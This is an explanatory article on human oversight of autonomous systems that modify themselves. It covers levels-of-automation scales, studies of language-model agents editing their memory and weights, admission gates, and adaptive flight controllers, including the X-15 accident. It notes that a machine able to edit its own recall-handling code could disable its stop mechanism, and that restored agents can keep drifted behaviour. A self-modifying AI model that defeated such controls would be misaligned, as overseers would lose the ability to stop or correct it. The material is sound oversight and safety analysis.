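# Human oversight of autonomous systems that can modify their own code and adapt

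## What it means to oversee a machine that changes itself

Human oversight of an autonomous system means monitoring a machine that works without step-by-step instructions and judging whether it behaves as it should. Aircraft autopilots, self-driving cars and software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) all need it. Some machines change themselves by retuning their settings, storing notes that steer later work, editing their own code or altering the numbers inside a neural network. Any of these changes can make an earlier approval outdated, because the person who tested and approved the machine usually assumed it would stay the same.

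The idea of a machine that changes itself is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing remarked in 1947 that letting a machine alter its own instructions would give it a way to learn from experience. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) opens with a quotation from him and describes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that edits itself. Whether people can keep up with such a machine depends partly on their role while it acts and partly on what it changes.

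### Where the person stands

An autonomous system repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, describes it this way in book passages reproduced in *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*. He likens this cycle to the military "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act).

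A patrol drone might guard a fenced depot at night. Its camera picks up a shape by the fence, and its software classifies the shape as a person and selects "follow" as the response. The motors turn the drone towards the fence, the camera takes the next picture, and the loop starts again. Sensing is the loop's input function, and deciding and acting are its output functions. A four-stage model of automation from 2000 divides input and output into two stages each.

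A guard can have one of three positions relative to this loop. With a human "in the loop", the drone hovers until the guard approves the pursuit. With a human "on the loop", it sets off by itself while the guard watches and can call it back. With a human "out of the loop", it patrols beyond radio range and the guard learns in the morning what it did.

These positions apply to a particular task at a particular time, so the same drone can occupy several of them in one night. Scharre's robot vacuum cleaner is supervised while he is at home and unsupervised once he goes out. The depot's drone likewise changes category when the guard leaves the screen. The drone may also choose its own route but need approval before it raises an alarm. In *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers, Williams and Scharre therefore treat autonomy as a property of functions, and Williams's chapter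 recommends replacing "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions".

Having a human in the loop guarantees less oversight than it seems to. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, cite a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises little or no judgment. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that models that grade autonomy concentrate on deciding and acting and neglect the "orient" phase of the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, where its creator, John Boyd, put almost all of the complexity. In the depot, the guard sees the drone turn and follow. If the software has mistaken a night-shift worker for an intruder, the error happened before the drone moved, and a screen that shows only decisions and movements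 will not reveal it.

### Automation, autonomy and adaptation

Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do. Autonomy is the machine's ability to do the task without human input once it is switched on. Adaptation is a change in the machine's behaviour, during operation, in response to what it encounters. A drone that flies the same rectangle every hour automates the patrol. One that is told to "keep the whole yard covered" and plans its own route has more autonomy. If it also raises its alarm threshold after a week of false alarms caused by a fox, it has adapted.

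Writers disagree about what "autonomous" means. Williams's chapter separates automatic systems, which turn a restricted set of inputs into outputs by fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which may respond differently to the same inputs. Scharre thinks the line between "automated" and "autonomous" lies mostly in the mind of the user, who stops calling a machine autonomous once it becomes familiar. Firlej and Taeihagh report that others reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn. That last usage merges two properties, acting without human involvement and changing with experience, but a machine can have one without the other. An old mechanical thermostat runs unattended and never changes its rule, while a drone could ask permission for every pursuit and still retrain its image recognition every night. The drone may well be harder to supervise, since its behavior can change after the supervisor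 has learned what to expect.

Self-modification is narrower than adaptation in the everyday sense. A drone that slows down in a gust because its program contains a rule about gusts adapts without changing itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as an agent's capability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. Whether a change counts therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) points out that an ordinary language model does not change its weights (the numbers set during training) while it answers questions. Later training counts as self-modification only if "the system" includes the training machinery and whatever starts it. By that standard, a drone modifies itself if it starts its own retraining on footage it has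 picked, but not if engineers retrain its software every month.

### What the machine changes

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sorts self-improving language-model systems by whether they update the model's weights or something else, such as memory, reusable instructions or the code that runs the model's tools. If we also count changes to the numerical settings of ordinary control systems, there are four kinds of change.

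| What changes | Example in the patrol drone | Can a person read the change? | Can a person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned parameters | How hard it steers against wind | Yes: a number with a known meaning | Yes, from a log of old values |
| Stored instructions or memory | A note to ignore movement at the east gate | The text, yes; its influence, only partly | Yes, together with whatever the note led to |
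| Program code | The routine that plans the route | Yes, given a programmer and time | Yes, from a saved version |
| Model weights | The network that tells people from shadows | Barely | Wholesale, from a saved copy |

In every row, undoing the change restores the machine but does not reverse what has already happened outside it, such as an intruder walking into the depot through the east gate on Tuesday.

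Tuned parameters are harder to oversee than they look because they can change so often. A controller may adjust itself many times a second, so a person reads a graph of the values instead of approving each change.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) favours changes to explicit context, which is text a person can read, over changes to parameters because each update stays "inspectable and reversible". It also warns that updates that each help on their own can accumulate, interact and damage behaviour that used to work.

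Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring a language-model agent's original self-description would also restore its behaviour. The original description told the agent to be careful and to admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original description but left the memories in place. A second model scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as whether to approve a vendor contract, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 at the start to 7.0 after the edit and the memories, then fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68 per cent of the increase remained. With five tasks and one family of models, the experiment only demonstrates a mechanism. The reversal was also partial, since clearing the memories as well would have recreated the starting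 condition. Someone who reverts a file therefore needs to know what else the system wrote while that file was in use.

Program code is designed to be readable, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) keeps a self-rewriting agent's changes readable by instructing it to make exactly one focused change at a time. Someone who can read a change may still not know its effect. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of code changes made by language models in complex systems is not meaningful, because even the system's developers often do not understand what a change will do. They do not rule out tests and formal guarantees, which examine the change without relying on a person to watch it happen.

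Weights are the hardest to read, though work by Fan and colleagues shows that the method used to change them can be readable. They gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a limited number of trial runs, and they blocked the usual training methods. The model wrote short programs that changed its weights. One available tool replaced a weight matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, which weakens by a fraction α whatever W contributes along one direction u of the model's internal state. A person can read that formula but has to run the model to find out how the direction u affects its answers. Over eight sessions the model withdrew its edit five times, and its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion parameters, submitted an edit that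 reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Nobody would have predicted that from reading the new weights, but a short test reveals it immediately.

Tallam offers a rough formula for how much supervision each kind of change needs. It multiplies how often the change happens, how strongly it affects later behaviour and how hard it is to reverse, then divides by how easily a person can observe it. With illustrative scores, an agent's self-description comes out at 0.02, memory at 0.61 and weights at 0.90, even though the self-description changes most often. Tallam presents the scores as heuristics, and different scores can change the ranking. For example, Tallam gives changes to weights a reversibility of 0.10 out of 1, but someone who keeps a complete copy of the old weights could defend 0.90. That would lower the result for weights to 0.10, well below memory, although the copy helps only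 if somebody notices when to use it.

### Watching and stopping

Laws and standards often call for "human oversight" without specifying whether the human must be able to intervene. Manheim and Homewood divide what the phrase covers into control and oversight. They define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition taken from management research on company boards. In their account, control operates before or during the machine's activity and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones.

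Suppose the guard has a live picture from the drone but no recall button. The guard can watch the drone chase the night-shift worker across the yard and report it, but cannot stop it. Watching prevents harm only when it can trigger something that stops the machine, which is why Manheim and Homewood say that preventative oversight requires control. The guard's report can still prevent a repetition and warn other depots. Control can also work with nobody watching, as when the software sets a boundary that the drone cannot cross, and for machinery as fast as a car's fuel injection this is the only workable kind.

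The supervisor of a machine that modifies itself needs to be able to stop both its actions and its changes to itself. The recall button ends the drone's flight, but last night's new alarm threshold stays in place for the next one. To control the changes, the supervisor needs a way to refuse or reverse them, for instance through an admission gate, a check outside the system that decides whether to keep a change the system has proposed. An edit can also disable the recall button if the drone's own code handles the recall signal and the drone is allowed to edit that code. The stopping mechanism therefore has to be somewhere the machine's edits cannot reach.

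### Two tests of keeping pace

In one sense, human oversight keeps pace with a self-modifying system if people can review at least as many changes in a day as the system makes.

A hypothetical depot company runs 20 drones, and each makes 6 changes to itself a day, for a total of 120. One engineer reviews changes for 6 hours a day at 10 minutes each, which is enough for 36. The backlog grows by 84 a day and reaches 420 after five working days, so a change submitted then waits almost 12 working days for review. If changes take effect immediately, the drones fly for that time on settings nobody has examined. If changes wait for approval, the drones are protected from unreviewed changes but lose most of the benefit of adapting. Four engineers could keep up, and so could one who spent 3 minutes on each change. But shortening the reviews makes the test easy to cheat, because a hurried reviewer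 drifts towards the reflexive button-pressing that the US delegation described. The 10 minutes have to reflect the time a real judgment takes, including checking how each change combines with earlier ones, since six changes to one drone form 15 pairs.

The other test is latency, meaning whether a person can notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the machine before it does harm. Scharre (2016) bases his account of risk in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* on the time it takes a human to correct a system. He calls the damage the system could do in that time its "damage potential", which also depends on how hazardous the task is. A steering wheel in his view gives an inattentive person only "the illusion of control" in a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, but it may be a real safeguard in a slow car with an attentive driver.

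Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a change the drone made to itself causes it to overlook thin objects. It is flying at 10 metres a second towards a mast 40 metres away, so it will hit the mast in 4 seconds. The guard needs 2 seconds to notice, 3 to decide and 1 for the command to arrive and halt the drone. That is 6 seconds in total, which is too long to prevent the crash. At 5 metres a second, the guard has 8 seconds and can stop the drone with 2 to spare. Better training might cut a second from the decision, but the speed limit gives the guard 4 more seconds.

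A system can pass one test and fail the other. A drone that changes itself once a month passes the throughput test but can still reach the mast before the guard stops it. Slow harm can also fail the latency test. A raised alarm threshold causes no crash or odd movement, but alarms fail to sound, and the guard may notice nothing until after a burglary. Copying makes both fast and slow harm worse. Scharre observes that a software flaw in one machine is likely to exist in every identical machine, so the possible damage has to be counted across all of them. If the depot company copies one drone's edit to the other 19, the engineer still has only one change to read, but the guard has to stop 20 drones in the same 4 seconds.

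## Output functions and levels of automation, 1960 to 2000

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared people who control fast machines to a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react. He also worried that some machines had begun to revise how they played games. The engineers who later built scales of automation focused on whether the person or the machine decides, and mostly did not address machines that revise their own methods.

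### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he warned that a machine could finish its task before anyone worked out how it did so. Criticism would then come too late to prevent any damage. He concluded that people's understanding of a machine has to develop in step with its performance.

A stop button helps only if the supervisor knows when to press it. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. In his industrial example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Reacting faster would not have saved him, and it would not help a guard whose drone has raised its alarm threshold without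 notice.

Wiener took his example of a machine that revises itself from checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores every legal move with a formula such as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

and plays the move with the highest score. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on stay fixed, so an opponent who finds a trick can use it again. A learning program stops from time to time, goes through the record of past games and works out which weights would have fitted the wins best. It then plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training such programs clearly outplayed the person who had programmed them. He called the first kind a machine with a rigid policy and the second a machine whose policy itself improves with learning, and he thought the second kind had escaped the "completely effective control" of its maker.

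The example does not fully support that conclusion. A programmer who loses at checkers can still switch the computer off, and Wiener admitted that the list of factors the program weighed might be rigid. But the programmer could no longer foresee the program's moves from the instructions he had written.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Wiener had illustrated his fears with tales of magic that carries out requests literally. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces Samuel's answer that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, barring the odd malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. He added that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

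Samuel was right about his own program, whose new weights followed from a procedure he had written. But his argument was about where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener's was largely about time. Wiener's bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked for and still ruins him. Samuel could know every rule for changing the weights without knowing what they would be after 20 hours. Neither man persuaded the other. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on one of Wiener's earlier papers and praised it as level-headed, in contrast to the 1960 article.

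### Ten ways to share a decision

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) took a more practical approach to control in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects under water. They saw no prospect of a fully autonomous machine for such work at the time, so they looked for ways to give the computer part of the job. Their list of ten levels of automation became the standard one. The left half of the table below follows the condensed version reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), and the right half lists what remains for the person to do.

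| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses from all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the suggestion or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or withholds approval |
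| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes in time or lets it happen |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Waits for news that may not come |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

At level 5 the person is in the loop, since nothing happens without their approval. At level 6 the person is on the loop. At levels 7 to 9 the person can at most oversee the step, not control it, and the levels differ only in how much the person is told afterward.

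The table also omits the length of the veto period, although Wiener had argued that human control can fail when people have too little time to intervene. The guard in the earlier example needed 6 seconds to stop the drone. If the drone allows 10 seconds for a veto, level 6 describes the arrangement well. If it allows only 4, the drone still counts as level 6, but the guard can do no more than at level 7.

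The condensed list omits some of the original's detail. Sheridan and Verplank's table ran to three pages and had separate columns for the person and the computer, with arrows between them. Johnson and colleagues list its building blocks as requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. They point out that "stop" is missing, even though the description of level 6 has the computer inform the person in time to stop the action. The original title also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". A night's patrol contains hundreds of such steps, so the table does not give a single level for the whole drone.

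### Adding the input functions

The ten levels start from the point where there is something to decide. By then the computer may already have chosen what the person sees. Sheridan returned to the problem two decades later with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observe that the older scale mainly graded the selection of decisions and actions, which they call output functions. They added the input functions that come before a decision, and ended up with four stages:

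- Information acquisition is sensing and recording. A drone that points its own camera automates this stage, and so does software that filters out part of the footage before anyone sees it.
- Information analysis turns the data into an interpretation or a prediction, such as "a person, heading for the east gate".
- Decision selection is the choice of a response from the possible ones. This is where the ten levels fit best.
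- Action implementation is the physical execution, here the flight towards the fence.

Each stage has its own level, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have four different levels.

The four-stage model can distinguish between systems that the 1978 scale rates the same. Two drones could both wait for the guard's approval before following anyone, which is level 5 on that scale. If one shows live video, the guard can see the night-shift worker's reflective jacket and refuse. If the other shows only a map with a red dot labelled "intruder", the guard can only approve or reject a conclusion the software has already drawn, and will probably approve it. On the four-stage model, the drones match at the decision stage but differ in how they acquire and analyse information, so a designer can see which part of the guard's judgment the software has taken over.

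The model also lets a designer automate some stages more than others, which is hard to describe on a single scale. For example, a designer can automate the search for intruders almost completely and leave the choice of response to the guard. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed deciding how far to automate each stage by considering first the effects on human performance, then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The designer still has to determine the effects on performance through experiments with human operators.

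### Other ways to cut up the loop

Other schemes divide a machine's work differently. In sense-plan-act, the classical scheme in robotics, the robot uses its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, then makes a plan and executes it. Boyd's OODA loop originally described people in combat. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, wanted intermediate levels of automation that keep the operator involved. Their taxonomy splits control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each of these to the person, the computer or both.

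| Drone's task | Sense-plan-act | Boyd's loop | Endsley and Kaber | Four-stage model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film the fence | Sense | Observe | Monitor | Acquire information |
| Recognise a person | Sense | Orient | Monitor | Analyse information |
| List responses: follow, light up, raise the alarm | Plan | Decide | Generate | Select decision |
| Choose "follow" | Plan | Decide | Select | Select decision |
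| Fly to the fence | Act | Act | Implement | Implement action |

The rows do not line up perfectly, since some roboticists would count recognition as part of planning and Boyd's orienting overlaps with the choice of options. Still, the table shows where each scheme is coarse. Sense-plan-act treats filming and interpretation as one stage, so it cannot distinguish the drone with the video from the drone with the red dot. Endsley and Kaber's scheme has the same weakness on the input side but divides the output side more finely. It distinguishes a guard who may pick only from the drone's list from one who can add "phone the night shift" to it, whereas the four-stage model puts both under decision selection.

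Boyd's loop comes closest to allowing for learning, because its "orient" step includes how earlier experience shapes the interpretation of new observations. A drone that has learned to discount foxes orients itself differently from one that has not. But "orient" covers any act of interpretation, so the term doesn't distinguish between a drone following last month's rule and one following a rule it wrote an hour ago.

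### The case against numbered levels, and for them

Numbering the levels implies an order, but several researchers doubt that there is one. Johnson and colleagues ask what happens when the computer only fetches the options and the person selects one. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing them, it may have more power than the person, even though its task sounds like a low level of automation. Small differences in wording can change how much the computer filters. At level 3 in the list above, the computer narrows the options to a few. In a version for air traffic control from the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, it ranks them by priority, so the person can still see options that narrowing would remove.

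At the seventh level of Endsley and Kaber's scale, which they call a rigid system, the computer alone draws up the options and the person chooses among them. At the eighth level, the person may contribute options again, but the computer chooses. Moving up from the seventh level to the eighth therefore removes the person's power to choose but restores their power to propose options, and which level leaves the person more control depends on the task.

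Johnson and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "autonomy" that a single number cannot separate. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine that can find, select and carry out every option but always waits for permission is fully self-sufficient and has no self-directedness, and a position halfway up a scale describes neither fact. In a related objection, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, whereas on the 1978 scale more of one always means less of the other. He argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. A drone that plans its entire patrol but changes course whenever the guard taps the map would score high on each.

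David Kaber, who worked on levels of automation himself, later collected criticisms of them in a journal article. According to EE World's summary, the criticisms include that levels address the wrong design question and do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning replied that the whole framework was "approaching a crisis". John Lee thought that refining the question of "who does what" might help less than looking at a system from several perspectives.

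Sheridan argues that critics have asked too much of the scale. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and they never intended the scale as guidance for design. Johnson and colleagues report his remark that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. In his reply to Kaber he went further and doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and automation. That doubt fits the scale's modest purpose in 1978, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper he co-wrote, which promised "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate.

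Some researchers still defend levels as a way to help engineers, officers and policymakers talk to one another. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) built on a NASA framework that combines Boyd's loop with an eight-level scale. They named each level, marked whether it puts the human in, on or out of the loop, and designed control screens for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They showed two naval experts one screen with the boats at level 4, where the automation proposes tasks and a person selects, and another at level 6, where the automation carries out its best option and the person can intervene afterwards. Neither was better in every situation. The researchers then built a mixed version and showed it to two more experts. Its automation gathers and interprets information at level 6 and proposes ranked actions at level 4. It needs approval for dangerous actions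 but makes routine manoeuvres by itself.

Four experts looking at screens cannot establish that the mixed design is safer, and van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of who is in control. Their work shows that levels can be useful when designers apply them step by step. However, they class the human as in the loop at level 4, even though the automation carries out its own proposal if the person selects nothing within a set time. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is level 6, where the human is on the loop and can veto the automation's action. Two teams could therefore agree on the phrase "human in the loop" and build different machines. The critics are right that the numbers measure automation poorly, but describing each step in words, including the time limits, avoids most of their objections.

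### A drone that rewrites its rule

Even a careful description of every step can miss a change in the machine. For example, a drone might point its own camera, label what it sees and estimate the probability that a shape is a person. Its decision rule is to propose a pursuit whenever this estimate reaches 0.70. If a guard doesn't veto the proposal within 10 seconds, the drone flies off. After a week of false alarms, the drone, which has permission to edit its own rule, raises the threshold to 0.90.

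| Stage | What the drone does | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Points the camera and discards frames without movement | High | High |
| Information analysis | Labels each shape and estimates the likelihood of a person | High | High |
| Decision selection | Chooses a response and allows 10 seconds for a veto | Level 6 | Level 6 |
| Action implementation | Flies the pursuit | High | High |

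None of the grades changes, but the guard now receives fewer proposals. Suppose the camera picks up 40 shapes, of which 12 score at least 0.70 and 3 score at least 0.90. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts the guard's proposals from 12 to 3. A man climbing the fence scores 0.84 because a bush hides his legs. The drone would previously have proposed following him, but now it flies on. The guard can still veto any pursuit the drone proposes but has no say over those it does not propose.

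Some edits would change the grades. If the drone deleted the waiting period and merely reported its pursuits, decision selection would rise from level 6 to level 7. The model therefore registers an edit that changes who decides, but an edit to the drone's decision rule can leave every grade unchanged. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz explain why in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. In their reading, Sheridan's levels specify a relationship (who is responsible for starting, ending or interrupting a behaviour) and assume that the machine has some level of capability. They define a robot as a pair R = ⟨P, A⟩, where P is the hardware and A is an algorithm that may be self-modifying. When the drone edits its decision rule, it replaces A with a new algorithm A′ but leaves the hardware and the relationship unchanged.

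The designers of the scales had little reason to include a stage for changing A, because they expected a person to change it. Sheridan, in a text from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, lists programming the computer among the supervisor's tasks, along with planning and monitoring its operation. Designers also studied "adaptive automation", in which a system shifts between levels while it runs. Such a system might switch from approval to veto when the guard is busy. This changes who does the work, but the rule for doing it can stay as the programmer wrote it.

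One could apply the four-stage model to the editing by treating it as a separate task. The drone collects its false alarms, works out what they have in common, selects a new threshold and installs it. If the drone consults no one, decision selection for this task is at level 10, and an admission gate that waits for an engineer's approval would lower it to level 5. This is a sensible way to use the model, but a designer has to think of it, because nothing in the four stages prompts it. The designer also has to repeat the analysis if the drone can edit its procedure for finding new thresholds. Wiener had ranked policies, ways of revising policies and ways of judging those revisions as successive levels, and he saw no foreseeable limit to how many levels a machine could have.

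## Adaptive controllers and how they were verified, from 1967

The automation scales were designed for machines whose algorithms a person would change, but by the early 1960s control engineers were already flying machines that adjusted a number in their own algorithms. An adaptive controller measures how well it is steering and retunes itself while operating. Engineers have tried to make such controllers trustworthy by proving that the tuning rule is safe and, later, by surrounding the part that changes with a simple, fixed monitor.

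### A gain that corrects itself

A gain sets how strongly a controller responds to a signal. In the simplest adaptive rule, the gain k changes in proportion to the tracking error e, which is the response the designer wanted minus the response the machine produced:

change in k = γ × w × e

Here w is the signal that k multiplies, such as the commanded turn, and γ sets how fast the gain adapts.

Suppose the patrol drone should turn at 10 degrees a second. With its usual battery a gain of 1 achieves this, but a heavier battery cuts the effect of every command to 80 per cent, so the drone turns at 8. With γ at 0.005, the first update adds 0.005 × 10 × 2 = 0.1 to the gain, and the turn rate rises to 8.8. The error shrinks from 2 to 1.2 and then to 0.72 as the gain approaches 1.25. The controller corrects for the battery without information about it. If an engineer sets γ at 0.03 to speed up the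 correction, the drone overshoots to 12.8 degrees a second, then drops to 6.1, and each swing is larger than the last.

A stability proof shows that such swings cannot grow. Let the turn rate y build up according to dy/dt = −ay + bkw, where a and b are positive constants, and let the desired turn rate follow the same equation with an ideal gain k*. The usual method, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, follows one quantity that combines the tracking error with the error in the gain:

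V = e² + (b/γ)(k − k*)²

The drone's motion contributes −2ae² − 2b(k − k*)we to the rate of change of V, and the update rule contributes +2b(k − k*)we. The terms containing the gain cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −2ae². V therefore never rises, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. This holds however large γ is in this idealised drone, whose gain changes continuously.

That result doesn't carry over to a real drone, because the cancellation works only if the equation for the turn rate is complete. This means that an ideal gain exists and stays constant, nothing outside pushes the drone, and a command reaches the turn rate through a single lag. In practice, motors and flexible frames add further lags, and wind pushes the drone.

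### The loss of an X-15

One of the three X-15s, American rocket planes that reached the edge of space, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The MH-96 flew before theorists had general stability proofs for such systems, and its tuning rule was cruder than the one above. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small.

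At high altitude the tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, so the gain climbed to its maximum. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, the gain should have fallen, but slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation that was supposed to lower it. Pilot commands and electrical noise sometimes drove the gain too low. The gain was away from its intended value most of the time, and the pilot usually did not notice.

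The system flew 65 times from December 1961, and NASA judged it superior to the fixed-gain systems for flights out of the atmosphere. But it deprived pilots of information by automatically compensating for the change in balance that normally confirms that the landing gear has moved, and they were "somewhat uncomfortable about the loss of familiar cues". Electronic failures generally went unnoticed, partly because the gain adjusted to make up for them. It is harder for a supervisor to tell from the aircraft's behaviour that something has changed when such a controller adapts well.

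Major Michael Adams died on the 65th flight, on 15 November 1967. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to an experiment on the wing tip for which managers had not required environmental testing. One minute after launch, the experiment's motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. On the ground, the data from the aircraft became erratic and did not match the radar. A team member reported that Adams had a control problem, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that he looked "real good".

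Adams switched to manual control of the thrusters but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive, and 7 seconds after that the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the system. They also blame a display whose meaning changed between two modes and the lack of a backup for the failed computer. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise stresses how failures of power, controls and instruments affected the pilot's decisions. The adaptive controller therefore contributed to the accident but did not start it, as NASA's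 *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* also concludes. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) states that no other aerospace accident had killed crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The overloaded pilot had little chance to diagnose the oscillation and stop it in seventeen seconds. But almost three minutes passed between the first arcing and the spin, and Barshi and colleagues think ground control would very likely have saved the flight by aborting when the malfunctions became clear. There was an off switch, but nobody connected the warning signs in time to intervene.

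### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive rules were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that the proofs did not apply to any physical machine. All of the proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of successive lags between a command and the response. They also left out persistent outside disturbances. Real machines always face disturbances and always have some fast motion that the designer did not model, such as the vibration of a wing.

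In their counterexample, the designer assumes the machine follows 2/(s + 1), the engineer's notation for a single lag. The real machine has an extra factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which describes a fast, well-damped motion that barely matters when commands change slowly. The controller should make the machine respond like 3/(s + 3), a somewhat quicker single lag. With the initial gains, the extra motion delays the response by half a cycle when the command oscillates at 16.1 radians a second, or about 2.6 cycles a second. Each correction then effectively has the wrong sign and strengthens the oscillation it should damp.

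| Command | Disturbance | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Output and gains grow until the system becomes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, but a gain drifts until the system becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Output settles for a long time with an error, then instability |

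A designer could avoid the instability in the first row by forbidding fast commands. The instabilities in the last two rows are worse, because nobody can forbid disturbances and the output shows little sign of instability beforehand. The drift is easiest to see when the controller has to hold a value x at zero. The signal w is then x and the error is −x, so the update rule becomes "change in k = −γx²". Because x² is never negative, errors in either direction push the gain k the same way, and nothing brings it back.

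Nguyen works through such a case in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*. Over 5,000 seconds, x falls from 1 to about 0.03, so an operator watching the output would see the system getting steadier. Meanwhile, the gain falls from 0 to about −188 and is still falling. A person supervising such a controller has to watch the gains as well as the behaviour.

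Testing can easily miss the drift. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If a controller fails after 10 minutes under some disturbance, it takes 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, to fail under a tenth of that disturbance, so it would pass a one-hour acceptance test. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. When they published a journal version in 1985, the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because the paper had already caused years of discussion.

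### Repairs to the rule

Later designs limit how far the gains can go, or add a term to the update rule that pulls them back. A simple version of such a rule is "change in k = γ × (w × e − σ × k)", where the σ × k term pulls the gain toward zero in proportion to its size. This stops the drift, but it also pulls on a correct gain, so the controller no longer drives the error all the way to zero.

In one of Nguyen's examples, with very fast adaptation, the original rule became unstable when he delayed its commands by 0.002 seconds. A rule with his version of the damping term tolerated a delay of almost 0.28 seconds, but the system settled at 1.5 instead of the target of 1. If the unknown part of the system could destabilise it, his proof also requires the designer to know in advance how large that part can be. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and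 colleagues, proves that stopping the gains at a boundary gives robustness to unmodelled dynamics in linear systems where sensors can measure every relevant state.

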